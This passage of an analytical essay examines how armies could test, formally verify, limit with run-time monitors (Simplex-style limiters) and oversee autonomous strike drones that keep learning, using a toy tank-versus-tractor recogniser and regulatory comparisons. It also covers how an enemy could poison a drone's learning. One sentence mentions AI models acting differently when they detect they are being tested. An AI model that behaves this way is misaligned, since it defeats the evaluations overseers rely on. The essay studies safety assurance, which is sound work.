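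Drone B would rarely qualify for that large saving, because a version that flew for one week does not have an almost unlimited record. Confidence also falls over a long series of updates. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that each update did not make the drone less safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that none of 52 updates did so is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4 per cent. Later updates may repair the damage, but the assessor cannot assume that they will.

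The result is also very sensitive to φ. If the assessor had started out 95 per cent sure, the formula would require no new trials, and the paper acknowledges that old experience could in theory be enough to skip testing. One of the researchers who revisited the RAND problem made the general point in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. The army should therefore base φ on a record of earlier updates. If it had carefully tested 100 retrained versions and 8 had become more dangerous to farm vehicles, a figure near 0.9 would be reasonable for the next one, provided the engineers trained it in the same way. A similar figure for Drone C seems hard to obtain, since nobody chooses or checks its updates.

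*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that even when a new version is certainly better than the old one, using beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one is optimistic. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the old version of a drone never attacks tractors and a 50% chance that it attacks half of them. A repair reduces the second rate to 1 in 1,000, so the new version is certainly no worse. After 20 trials without an attack, someone who still used the old prior would expect a failure rate of less than one in a million, because a drone that attacked half the tractors would almost certainly have been caught. The correct figure is about 1 in 2,000, because 20 trials would probably miss a fault that occurs only once in 1,000 encounters.

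The exact wording of the belief also matters. In earlier papers, the City researchers assumed only that the new version was probably no worse overall, without adding "however safe the old one was". Under that assumption, a longer clean record for the old version could eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because the record suggests that the old version was excellent, and that could be exactly the case in which the new version is worse.

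#### Changed surroundings and poor records

The same approach can deal with a change in surroundings. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that keeps the same software while winter turns to summer in the same city. Dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14 per cent of driving situations in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so they assign 90 per cent confidence to summer being no worse than winter. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer situations, the winter record raises confidence from 84 to about 90 per cent, and a longer winter record would add little.

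If about eight units of old evidence are worth one unit of new evidence, the old evidence is useful when there is plenty of it. But the paper's example involves a move to easier conditions, and the paper leaves software updates for future work. Armies often face harder conditions, because the enemy has every reason to create them, and the recogniser changes at the same time.

Evidence from earlier use is also only as reliable as the records of it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned movement. The software can fail by interrupting needlessly or by not interrupting when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, reliability claims can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.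 Similarly, if the drones' log shows only 4 errors in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell whether the drones missed four tanks or bombed four tractors.

Salako and Muhammad also describe how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether a decision was right. If the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise to tell whether the braking was necessary. With a drone, an analyst may have to identify a vehicle from burnt wreckage, or decide whether one that drove away was a tank. If these cases are left out of the records, the measured rate could look better than the true one.

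Armies could also collect evidence by introducing each new version in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for self-driving cars, with safe use on a small scale supporting use on a larger one. A new version of Drone B might first run on a few drones far from any farm, or film vehicles without attacking. Filming is safer and gives more relevant evidence about tractors. But each stage takes time, and with weekly updates the version would be out of date soon after it reached the whole fleet.

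### What simulation can add

Simulation allows far more trials than any test range. A computer can place a tractor under a thousand different trees and vary the light, the dust and the camera angle. But if the software models leaves inaccurately, every run contains the same error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on self-driving cars, explains that repeating simulations can reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, but not systematic errors in the model. A million simulated flights without a failure may therefore give an extremely precise estimate of the weapon's reliability that doesn't hold under real trees.

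Testers can measure how closely a simulation matches reality by running the same case both in the field and in simulation. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses such pairs to estimate how simulated results relate to real ones, then adds more simulated results to make the estimate of real performance more precise. This helps only if the simulated results predict the real ones.

The gain depends on the correlation between the paired results, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relationship. In the standard calculation, n real trials with unlimited simulation are worth at most n / (1 − correlation²) real trials without it. So 100 field trials are worth at most about 526 if the correlation is 0.9, and about 133 if it is 0.5. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports one comparison, in experiments with robots, where the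 correlation was about −0.05 and more simulation did not make the estimate any more precise. Moderate correlations reduced the number of real trials needed, but some uncertainty always remained.

Rare failures make this especially difficult. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 100 paired flights will contain no real failure about nine times out of ten, leaving nothing to compare with the simulated failures. Comparing the scores would be better. If a tractor scores 0.62 in the field and 0.60 in simulation, and hundreds of other pairs are similarly close, the army has some reason to trust the simulator for the version tested. An update could make the recogniser respond to something the simulator draws badly, such as leaves, and the engineers would then need new pairs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues for firmer statistics in this kind of testing,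 including for claims about how faithful a simulator is.

### Why a good test may not predict a war

Even a frozen drone can pass its test and then exceed the permitted error rate in use. Suppose Drone A attacks 1 in 200 tractors that stand under trees and 1 in 10,000 of the others. On a test range where 5 per cent of the tractors are under trees, its overall rate is about 1 in 2,900, well within the limit. On a front where farmers hide 60 per cent of their tractors under trees, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 330, even though the drone's error rate for each group of tractors is the same.

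The army can protect itself by testing under each condition separately, but it would then need 2,995 error-free trials for tractors under trees alone, and 29,950 for ten such conditions. It also has to think of the conditions beforehand, because a tester who never considered trees would have no reason to count those tractors separately.

An enemy makes this much worse, because random trials estimate only how often a weakness comes up by chance. A flaw that affects 1 vehicle in 10,000 will probably not appear in 2,995 trials, but if it makes the drone ignore tanks with a certain pattern of netting, the enemy can put that netting on every tank. Statistical testing therefore has to be combined with a search by people who try to fool the weapon. If their search fails, it shows only that they did not find a way in the time they had, and it cannot give an error rate as random trials can.

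An enemy can also interfere with Drone C's learning. Suppose the drone treats an explosion of ammunition after a strike as proof that it hit a military vehicle. An enemy could hide ammunition in a few tractors, and each explosion would then raise the scores of other tractors. The enemy might gain from this if the drone wasted its bombs or caused a scandal. The test before delivery could not reveal the problem because the drone would not yet have learned the faulty lesson.

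Learning can also damage a skill without enemy interference. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the toy recogniser shows how it happens. A tractor in the open, with inputs (1, 0.3, 0), scores 0.44, so the drone correctly leaves it alone. Suppose the drone then moves to a front where tanks point their guns away from the camera, which may produce the same three inputs. The software labels such a tank an armoured vehicle and updates the first two weights, using a step size of 0.5. After nine such pictures, the score has risen to 0.81. The drone can now find tanks with hidden guns but no longer leaves tractors alone, because both skills depended on the same weights.

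A larger recogniser would have more inputs for telling the two apart, but it would still need pictures of tractors to learn the difference. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. Drone B's engineers can do this every week from their archive, then run the regression test to see whether it worked. Drone C could also carry a small archive, but it may lack both the storage for a good selection and the time in flight to test itself on those examples.

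Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a realistic trial would be less informative about a weapon that used one.

### What governments and advisers have asked for

Official documents call for realistic tests but don't specify how many are enough. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as requiring rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing both during development and under operational conditions. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operators intended should stop or seek further human input. These requirements are sensible, and Drone A could in principle meet them before delivery, but for a drone that changes, it is difficult to decide when the tests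 have to start again.

Supporters of checks throughout a learning weapon's service life often cite a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Continuing checks are necessary for Drones B and C, but given the arithmetic, a general commitment to them is not enough. A force also has to say which old test results it will carry over and what evidence justifies doing so.

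*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), written for an international commission on military AI, suggests a public database of autonomous capabilities and their known risks. Each weapon's developers would also keep a fuller, probably secret record from design through testing to use. They would note how each capability interacts with the others and update the record if the intended use changes. In the paper's example of a system that recognises human targets, testers would ask whether their data are detailed enough and whether disguises, camouflage or decoys can fool the system.

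The proposal would help with several of the problems above, especially enemy deception and unforeseen interactions. It doesn't set a failure rate or a number of trials. For Drone B, the record would also need a separate entry for every version, with its test results and an explanation of any results carried over from earlier versions. For Drone C, the developers could record the learning procedure and its limits, but they would need engineering proofs and safety mechanisms to make sure those limits hold. An army could also keep a detailed record and run very few of the tests in it.

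### A trial that could settle the question

The main uncertainty is whether evidence that is cheaper to gather than flight trials can predict a changed weapon's mistakes in the field. An army could test this directly over a year of Drone B releases. Before each of the 52 releases, engineers would use only stored pictures, comparisons with the previous version and simulation to predict whether the new version met the limit of 1 in 1,000. They would write down the prediction and could not change it later. An independent team would then fly each version, without live bombs, over 60 farm vehicles in places the engineers had not seen. Another team could disguise the vehicles and move them around.

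That makes 3,120 flights, only slightly more than a full test of one version. If the engineers had approved every version and none attacked a farm vehicle, the army could be 95 per cent confident that the average rate for the year, in conditions like those of the trial, was below 1 in 1,000. Sixty flights per version would also probably catch any version that had gone badly wrong. One that attacked 5 per cent of farm vehicles would have about a 95 per cent chance of attacking at least one during its 60 flights. If the field team found such a version after the engineers had approved it, the army would have strong evidence that its shortcuts were unsafe.

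For Drone C, the team would copy the recognisers of randomly chosen drones at random moments during a long exercise and fly those copies in the same way. The engineers would have to make their predictions before the exercise, knowing only the starting recogniser, the learning procedure and its limits. If the predictions proved correct even while the other team tried to mislead the drones, that would be the first good reason to think testing before launch can cover what a weapon learns afterwards. No armed force appears to have published a trial of either kind.

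## Whether engineers can limit what a weapon learns

A test of Drone C before launch would be much more useful if engineers could guarantee that the drone would stay close to what they tested. The legal case for repeated reviews depends on the same guarantee. Engineers can try to provide it by fitting a component that blocks certain actions, by proving that the recogniser cannot make certain mistakes, or by agreeing in advance which changes they may make and which tests must come before those changes.

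### A simple component that can overrule the learned one

A run-time limiter is a simpler, separately tested component that blocks or overrides the learned component when it leaves approved limits. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its designers wanted to try out new control software on dangerous machines and to update that software safely during operation, so the design suits software that changes in use. It has three parts:

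- a high-performance controller, which does the normal work and which nobody has proved safe;
- a safe controller, which does much less but is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly;
- a monitor, which applies a switching rule to decide which of the two is in charge.

On Drone C, the high-performance controller would be the recogniser and the software that steers towards whatever the recogniser finds. This controller could keep learning, but its commands would have to pass through the monitor to reach the motors or the bomb release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shielding, which rejects or alters a single action, from switching, which hands control to the safe controller. Drone C's monitor would be shielding if it blocked the release of a bomb over a village, and switching if it had the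 safe controller fly the drone home because the position sensor had failed.

Aviation already uses this idea. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground, and takes over if the pilot is about to crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup controller as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The manoeuvre works regardless of why the pilot is flying at a hillside, so it would still work if a learning autopilot replaced the pilot. But avoiding the ground is an easy task in one respect, because the ground is clearly defined and rarely moves.

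The switching rule is usually the hardest part to design. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) explains that designers must be able to separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones. For a boundary on a map, they can do this with arithmetic, and the result does not depend on what the recogniser has learned. Suppose Drone C flies at 20 metres a second, the monitor checks its position twice a second, and the position may be wrong by 10 metres. In a 45-degree bank, the drone needs about 41 metres to turn away from a line ahead. It can also travel 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must order the turn at least 10 + 10 + 41 = 61 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for wind. At 40 metres a second, the figure rises to about 193 metres.

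The safe controller used as a fallback can also be hard to build, since an aeroplane, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that engineers may struggle to build a fallback that they can prove safe, and proposes checking the fallback's plans during operation instead. The fallback may then contain errors, because the system can always return to the last plan that passed the check.

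Drone C has an easier fallback for its most dangerous action, because it can simply keep the bomb. The 2012 US directive that Firlej and Taeihagh describe accepts this response, and it works even if the enemy is jamming the radio. (This isn't true of every weapon. An air-defence gun that holds its fire may let a missile through.)

### What a limiter can check on Drone C

Several useful limits depend only on quantities that a small, frozen program can measure.

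| Limit | What the limiter measures | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The drone's position and where a bomb would land | Turns the drone back or refuses to release the bomb | An enemy can jam or fake satellite signals |
| Time | Minutes since launch | Sends the drone home | A headwind may leave too little battery for the return |
| Speed | Speed over the ground | Reduces motor power | A gust can push the drone over the limit |
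| Strikes | Bombs released | Locks the bomb release | The count includes good and bad strikes alike |

A bomb dropped from 100 metres by a drone flying at 20 metres a second lands about 90 metres further on, so a limiter that checks only the drone's position could allow a strike outside the permitted area. The learning software must also be unable to alter the limiter's map, clock or counter, which probably means running the limiter on a separate processor.

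With those precautions, the army can guarantee some limits on what a drone will do even as it keeps learning. If each of the 500 drones may release only one bomb per flight, within ten kilometres of a stated point and within forty minutes, then learning cannot lead to a 501st strike or an attack on a town thirty kilometres away. In 2018 the Office of the US Secretary of Defense recommended that developers of adaptive systems build in run-time limits of this kind early on.

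None of this protects a tractor inside the area. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check every property during operation, because some depend on hidden physical facts, future events or information the system doesn't have. Whether a vehicle is civilian often depends on who is driving it and why. Even telling a tractor from a tank would require the limiter to have its own object recogniser, which would make its own mistakes.

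However, engineers could freeze the limiter's recogniser. Suppose Drone C carries a frozen copy of Drone A's tested recogniser and may attack only if both its own recogniser and the copy score the object above 0.8. After learning about tree lines, Drone C scores the tractor under trees at 0.81, but the frozen copy still scores it at 0.49 and blocks the attack. Drone C scores the tank under trees at 0.96 and the frozen copy scores it at 0.85, so Drone C may attack. Whatever Drone C learns, it cannot attack an object in an image that Drone A would have rejected. If tests have shown that Drone A attacks fewer than 1 farm vehicle in 1,000, the same limit applies to Drone C as long as the operating conditions match those in the tests.

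That last condition is easy to break. If the learning software also chooses the flight path, it may start approaching vehicles from angles at which the frozen copy makes more mistakes. Engineers would therefore have to set a fixed approach path or test the frozen copy from every angle the drone is allowed to use. Freezing the copy only prevents learning from adding new mistakes, so the copy still has all of Drone A's own weaknesses.

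A limiter can also help the learned component improve. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains a neural controller during operation after it proposes a potentially unsafe action, then returns control to it. The paper applies the method to a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. In cases like these, a monitor can detect unsafe actions by measuring something such as the distance to an obstacle or a patient's blood sugar, so every intervention provides a reliable label for training. Drone C could learn to stay out of a forbidden area in the same way, but it could learn to recognise tractors this way only if the limiter already recognised them.

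### Proving that a network never does something

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system against its specification. A test covers a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input in a stated range. For the toy recogniser, engineers might want to prove this property:

For every object with x₁ between 0.9 and 1, x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 and x₃ between 0 and 1, the score is below 0.8.

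The property is that an object that runs on tracks but only faintly resembles something with a gun barrel is never a target, however many trees surround it. There are infinitely many such inputs, so nobody can test them all. Instead, a solver, a program that searches for proofs, looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the range that scores 0.8 or more. If the solver can show that none exists, it has proved the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same convention for an annual contest between solvers.

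The proof is short in the toy case because all three weights are positive. The highest score in the range is therefore 0.55, which occurs where all three inputs are as large as possible, at (1, 0.4, 1).

Real networks are harder to verify because many of their neurons switch on and off. The most common kind, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a neuron that computes max(0, x₂ − 0.5). Over the range in the example it is always off, so the solver can replace it with zero. If x₂ could go up to 0.8, the solver might have to examine both the off and on cases. Each case is a system of linear equations and inequalities, which computers handle well. But ten undecided neurons can produce 1,024 combinations, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited reach of earlier solvers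 to this growth.

*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers could. It puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the Reluplex solver temporarily lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as the search continues, so it can often avoid a split. Today's leading tools first calculate rough limits on each neuron's output, then split the problem only where those limits are too loose to settle it.

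### From collision avoidance to camera images

Reluplex worked successfully on ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A typical property is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could state this property exactly because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

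In the first studies, checking a single property could take anything from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have since settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools each proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the method is useful both for finding faults and for certifying their absence.

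The 2025 contest attracted eight teams and the 2026 contest thirteen tools. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The results for camera images were more mixed:

| Type of network in 2026 | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Indoor objects under tiny camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99 |
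| Small photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |

So solvers can now handle networks that might fit on a small drone, although they can't answer every question about them. The contest also included a network with 138 million parameters. Size may no longer be the main obstacle to verifying Drone A's recogniser.

A bigger obstacle is stating the right property to prove. Most of the image questions concern robustness, which means that the network's answer for a particular photograph stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. The test with camera movements used movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An army wants to know that the drone will not attack any tractor, but nobody can define, pixel by pixel, the set of all pictures that show a tractor. A proof about 300 stored photographs and slight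 variations of them is stronger than a test on the photographs alone, but it doesn't cover a tractor of a different make.

One way around this is to define the range with a generator, a network that draws pictures. In another part of the contest, a generator draws a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, and the solver checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within stated limits. The best tools settled 20 of these 21 questions, although the pictures were at most 64 pixels wide. Engineers could try the same with a generator that draws tractors. The proof would then cover every tractor the generator can draw in the chosen range, but not a real tractor that it cannot draw.

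The tools make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. An AI coding system largely built the second-place tool, under its developers' direction, over two months. The results can still be useful, but an army should not rely on a single tool to establish that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a written proof that a separate program can check.

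### What happens to a proof when the weights change

A proof applies to one set of parameters. When Drone C raises the toy recogniser's weight for trees from 0.2 to 1.7, the score at (1, 0.4, 1) rises from 0.55 to 0.85. That input is now a counterexample, so the property that engineers had proved is no longer true. An update could also leave the property true, but engineers would have to check again to know.

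Starting from scratch is feasible for Drone B, which updates weekly, but not for Drone C, which updates every minute. A set of 200 image questions with a limit of 100 seconds each takes up to about five and a half hours.

Incremental verification reduces the work by reusing the old proof. The solver records how it split the problem into cases and tries the same splits first on the new version. If the weights have hardly changed, most of those splits will still work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare et al., 2023) reported that this made checks of modified networks 3.8 times faster on average for ACAS Xu and 2.4 times faster for difficult image networks. A 2.4-fold speedup would cut the five and a half hours to a little over two, which would help Drone B but still be far too slow for Drone C.

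Engineers can also save work when checking the whole system. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers who update one component need not recheck everything around it if they show that it still meets the guarantees on which the other parts rely. For example, if the new recogniser always delivers a score between 0 and 1 within a tenth of a second, the steering software and the limiter need no new proof. The recogniser itself still needs one if the army wants to make any claim about how it handles tractors.

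The most promising way to give reviewers the kind of limit they would need for Drone C is to prove the property once for a whole range of weights and then stop the software from leaving that range. In the toy case, the highest score in the property stays below 0.8 as long as the weight for trees stays below about 1.38 and nothing else changes. After each update, a few lines of frozen code could check this weight and move it back to 1.38 if it had risen above that. The proof would then hold even if Drone C learned all day.

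The range allowed for each weight shrinks quickly as more weights can change. If the first weight may rise from 2 to 2.2 and the second from 2.5 to 2.8, the weight for trees must stay below about 1.06. The problem is much worse for a recogniser with a million weights. In a plain sum of a million inputs, each equal to 1, moving every weight by a thousandth in the worst direction changes the total by 1,000, while a change of about 1.2 was enough to break the toy proof. A proof has to allow for this case, even though real updates don't push every weight in the worst direction.

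Engineers can reduce the problem by freezing most of the recogniser and letting only the last few hundred weights learn. Researchers have started to work on proofs that cover a range of possible weights. NNV, a Vanderbilt University tool that competed in a 2026 verification contest, can now analyse changes to a network's weights as well as to its inputs. The contest's published problems still use networks with fixed weights, so its results don't show how much learning a tool could cover for a realistic recogniser.

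### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans will want to retrain it as new scans arrive, but in the United States a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes together with the original device. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for such changes to AI software in December 2024.

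A predetermined change control plan, as the FDA calls it, has three parts. First, the company describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and delivering the update, including the requirements that a new version must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. The company may release a new version without asking the FDA again only if that version meets the stated requirements. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process, and a plan generally cannot change what the device is for.

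The guidance allows for updates that software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so in principle even a medical version of Drone C could have a plan. But the company would have to show how the software tests each change before patients depend on it.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a comparable rule. Systems it classes as high-risk must pass an assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes in a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to prevent, as far as possible, biased outputs from feeding back into what the system later learns, which is what happens if Drone C treats its own confident scores as correct labels.

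However, Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither Drone B nor Drone C would have to follow these rules. A defence ministry could still adopt the same method voluntarily, and a company that also sold the recogniser for civilian use would have to comply for that use.

Another European law, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, makes a product's ability to keep learning a factor in whether it is defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions the directive in support of a broader argument about autonomous systems, that a harm is legally foreseeable if its general kind is foreseeable, even if its details are not. On this view, a responsible official who approves a system that learns must also limit its authority and keep the power to withdraw it. The argument draws mainly on civil liability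 in peacetime, and a court might not apply it to combat. But it suggests that an army with a working limiter available would find it hard to justify not using it.

### A plan for Drone B

A plan of the FDA's kind would suit Drone B well, since engineers already retrain it in separate steps. An army's lawyers and engineers might agree on something like this:

1. Engineers may change the recogniser's weights each week, using footage from one named region. They may not add kinds of target, lower the threshold of 0.8 or alter the limiter.
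2. Two analysts label every frame separately, and a third settles disagreements. A fixed share of every training set comes from older footage, so the recogniser doesn't forget what it knew.
3. A team that does not train the drone runs each version on a sealed set of farm vehicles, buses and ambulances. The version must make no more mistakes of any kind than the last version that lawyers approved, and it must find at least as many tanks.
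4. Another team spends a day trying to fool the new version with disguised vehicles.
5. Ten drones carry the new version for two days and only film. If analysts find no new kind of mistake, a named officer signs the release for the other drones.
6. If a drone attacks a civilian vehicle, every drone returns to the last approved version, and the plan stops until lawyers have examined the case.
7. The plan expires after six months, or earlier if the army moves to another region or the harvest begins.

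Under this plan, lawyers would examine the rules once and then only the exceptions, instead of all fifty-two versions. The plan also covers the urgent update for tanks disguised with tyres, because retraining the drone to recognise them is a permitted change. Two days of filming would be too slow for a commander who needs the update within hours, but the plan could allow the new version to fly at once if the limiter keeps it inside an area without farms.

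The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a state reviews its own weapons. A biopsy can often show whether the software was right about a tumour, but an analyst may never learn what a burnt vehicle was. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also study the software in order to deceive it. The plan therefore needs the team of deceivers in step 4, the early expiry in step 7, and somebody outside the unit that flies the drones to hold the sealed pictures.

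Drone C could not follow steps 2 to 5 in flight. At most, it could reject any update that failed on its onboard test pictures.

### What the limits cost

Limits on area, time and number of strikes make a weapon only slightly less useful. An army loses the use of a strip about 60 metres wide along the edge of the permitted area, and some attacks that it might have wanted to make outside that area. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes the general disadvantage of Simplex, which is that the safe controller may perform worse than the learned one. But a drone that occasionally flies home early still carries out most of its tasks.

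Limits on recognition give up more of the benefit of learning, because better recognition was the reason for letting the drone learn. If the frozen copy must also score an object above 0.8, Drone C can never attack a tank that Drone A would have missed in the same image. Learning can only make Drone C more selective about what it attacks, or better at finding places to search.

The army could loosen this limit by requiring the frozen copy to score an object above 0.6 instead of 0.8. Drone C could then learn to attack a tank with branches covering half its gun, which has inputs (1, 0.5, 1) and which the frozen copy scores at 0.61. Every object covered by the tractor property would remain safe, because none of them scores more than 0.55. But real tractors vary more than those objects do. Suppose tests show that the frozen copy scores 1 farm vehicle in 1,000 above 0.8 and 1 in 100 above 0.6.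 Lowering the requirement would then let the drone find more tanks, but it would also raise the maximum share of farm vehicles it could attack by mistake from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The cap on the weight for trees has a similar effect. At 1.38, the half-hidden tank scores 0.84 and becomes a target, so Drone C can learn something useful even with the limit. But it could not learn to attack the tank whose gun points away from the camera under any limit, because the toy recogniser cannot distinguish that tank from a tractor.

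Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. For one set of networks in the 2026 contest, researchers trained the same design to resist different amounts of change in the pixels. The network trained to resist changes of up to 2 steps on a scale of 255 classified about 84 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a solver could prove that the answer was right and that no change within that limit would alter it. For the network trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57 per cent classified correctly and 35 per cent proved. A drone using the second network would have stronger guarantees for some pictures but would misclassify many more.

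This weakens the case for Drone C, whose advantage over Drone B is that it can adapt within minutes instead of days. Tight limits remove much of what it could usefully learn in those minutes, while loose limits leave reviewers unable to say what it might do. There may be a middle ground, particularly for learning about wind, battery use or search patterns, where a simple limiter can check the results. For deciding what counts as a tank, Drone B with a good plan and fast updates would probably provide most of the benefit at a much lower risk.

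### A demonstration that could change this conclusion

A developer who disagrees could run a fairly simple contest. The developer would first publish the limits that Drone C will stay within, including a ceiling of 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 farm vehicles. An independent team would then control what 50 drones are exposed to for a month. The team could show them misleading vehicles, stage false explosions, fake their satellite signals and choose the order of events, but it could not open the drones or alter their software directly.

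At the end, each drone would fly without live bombs over 60 farm vehicles that neither side had chosen. The total of 3,000 passes would be just enough to support the ceiling if no drone attacked. Even one flight outside the permitted area or one extra bomb release would count as a failure, because the developer had promised that these were impossible.

The drones would also have to pass a test of usefulness, in which Drone A, a Drone B with daily updates and the limited Drone C all search for the same hidden tanks while the enemy changes its camouflage every few hours. If Drone C found no more tanks than Drone B, the army would have no reason to accept the extra difficulty of reviewing it. If it found many more and stayed within every published limit, that would be strong evidence that engineers can limit learning without making it useless. Phan and colleagues have combined a limiter with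 retraining for machines whose dangers a sensor can measure, but no armed force appears to have published a comparable result for a weapon that learns to recognise its targets.

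## Whether operators know the weapon or only trust it

Tests and limiters still leave some risk, and the officer who launches a drone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable over a particular stretch of farmland. To decide well, the officer needs to know how often the current version attacks farm vehicles in similar conditions. But the officer may have only a training course, a superior's assurance, the drone's reputation or a month without complaints to rely on.

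An officer has useful knowledge of a drone if he knows, for example, that version 31 attacked 3 of 3,000 farm vehicles in daylight tests over flat farmland. That gives him a failure rate for a particular version in particular conditions, which an investigator can check. If he knows only that the drone has never let his unit down, he has none of this information. A drone that attacks 5 per cent of farm vehicles still has about a 36 per cent chance of passing the first 20 without attacking any. The officer may also never hear about some mistakes, such as when somebody reports a burnt tractor as a tank.

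*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members' trust in AI partners depends on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Perceived effectiveness could come from a measured error rate or just from a good reputation. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that trust in military AI also depends on organisation, command, culture and leadership. That is probably right, but it means soldiers in a well-led unit may trust an unreliable drone.

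### Thin and thick trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the kind of trust that an autonomous weapon would require. Their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish two kinds of trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why someone acts, which helps to predict what they will do in a new situation. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover everything that happens in battle.

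Roff and Danks consider future weapons that adapt to new situations and make their own plans. Learning undermines thin trust because the weapon may behave in a new way even in a familiar situation. It also undermines thick trust because soldiers understand one another through beliefs, desires and reasons, which may not apply to a machine, particularly one that learns. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least in the near future, giving a weapon more autonomy may paradoxically lead soldiers to trust it less.

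Drone A is much simpler than the weapons they describe, and thin trust in it can be enough if the tests were good and the conditions of use match those of the tests. Like Drone A, Drone C makes no plans, but its learning removes the basis for thin trust. Thick trust seems an unlikely substitute, since a recogniser has no values or beliefs to understand. A recent error rate for tractors under trees would help a commander more. Thick trust would be most useful where nobody has measured an error rate, but in that case the commander can also choose not to launch.

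They propose three changes, and suggest that an army may need all of them:

- A specialist handler could work with each weapon, as handlers do with military animals.
- The whole unit could train with the weapon, from boot camp or on low-stakes missions.
- Armed forces could change how they develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

Giving each Drone C its own handler makes some sense, because each of the 500 drones may have learned something different. But a handler who has watched one drone pass 100 farm vehicles safely can rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent, and the drone may have changed while the handler was watching. A handler's experience with Drone B would go out of date with every weekly release. Training with the whole unit has a similar problem, because it may make soldiers comfortable with a version the army is about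 to replace.

### Trust that matches the weapon

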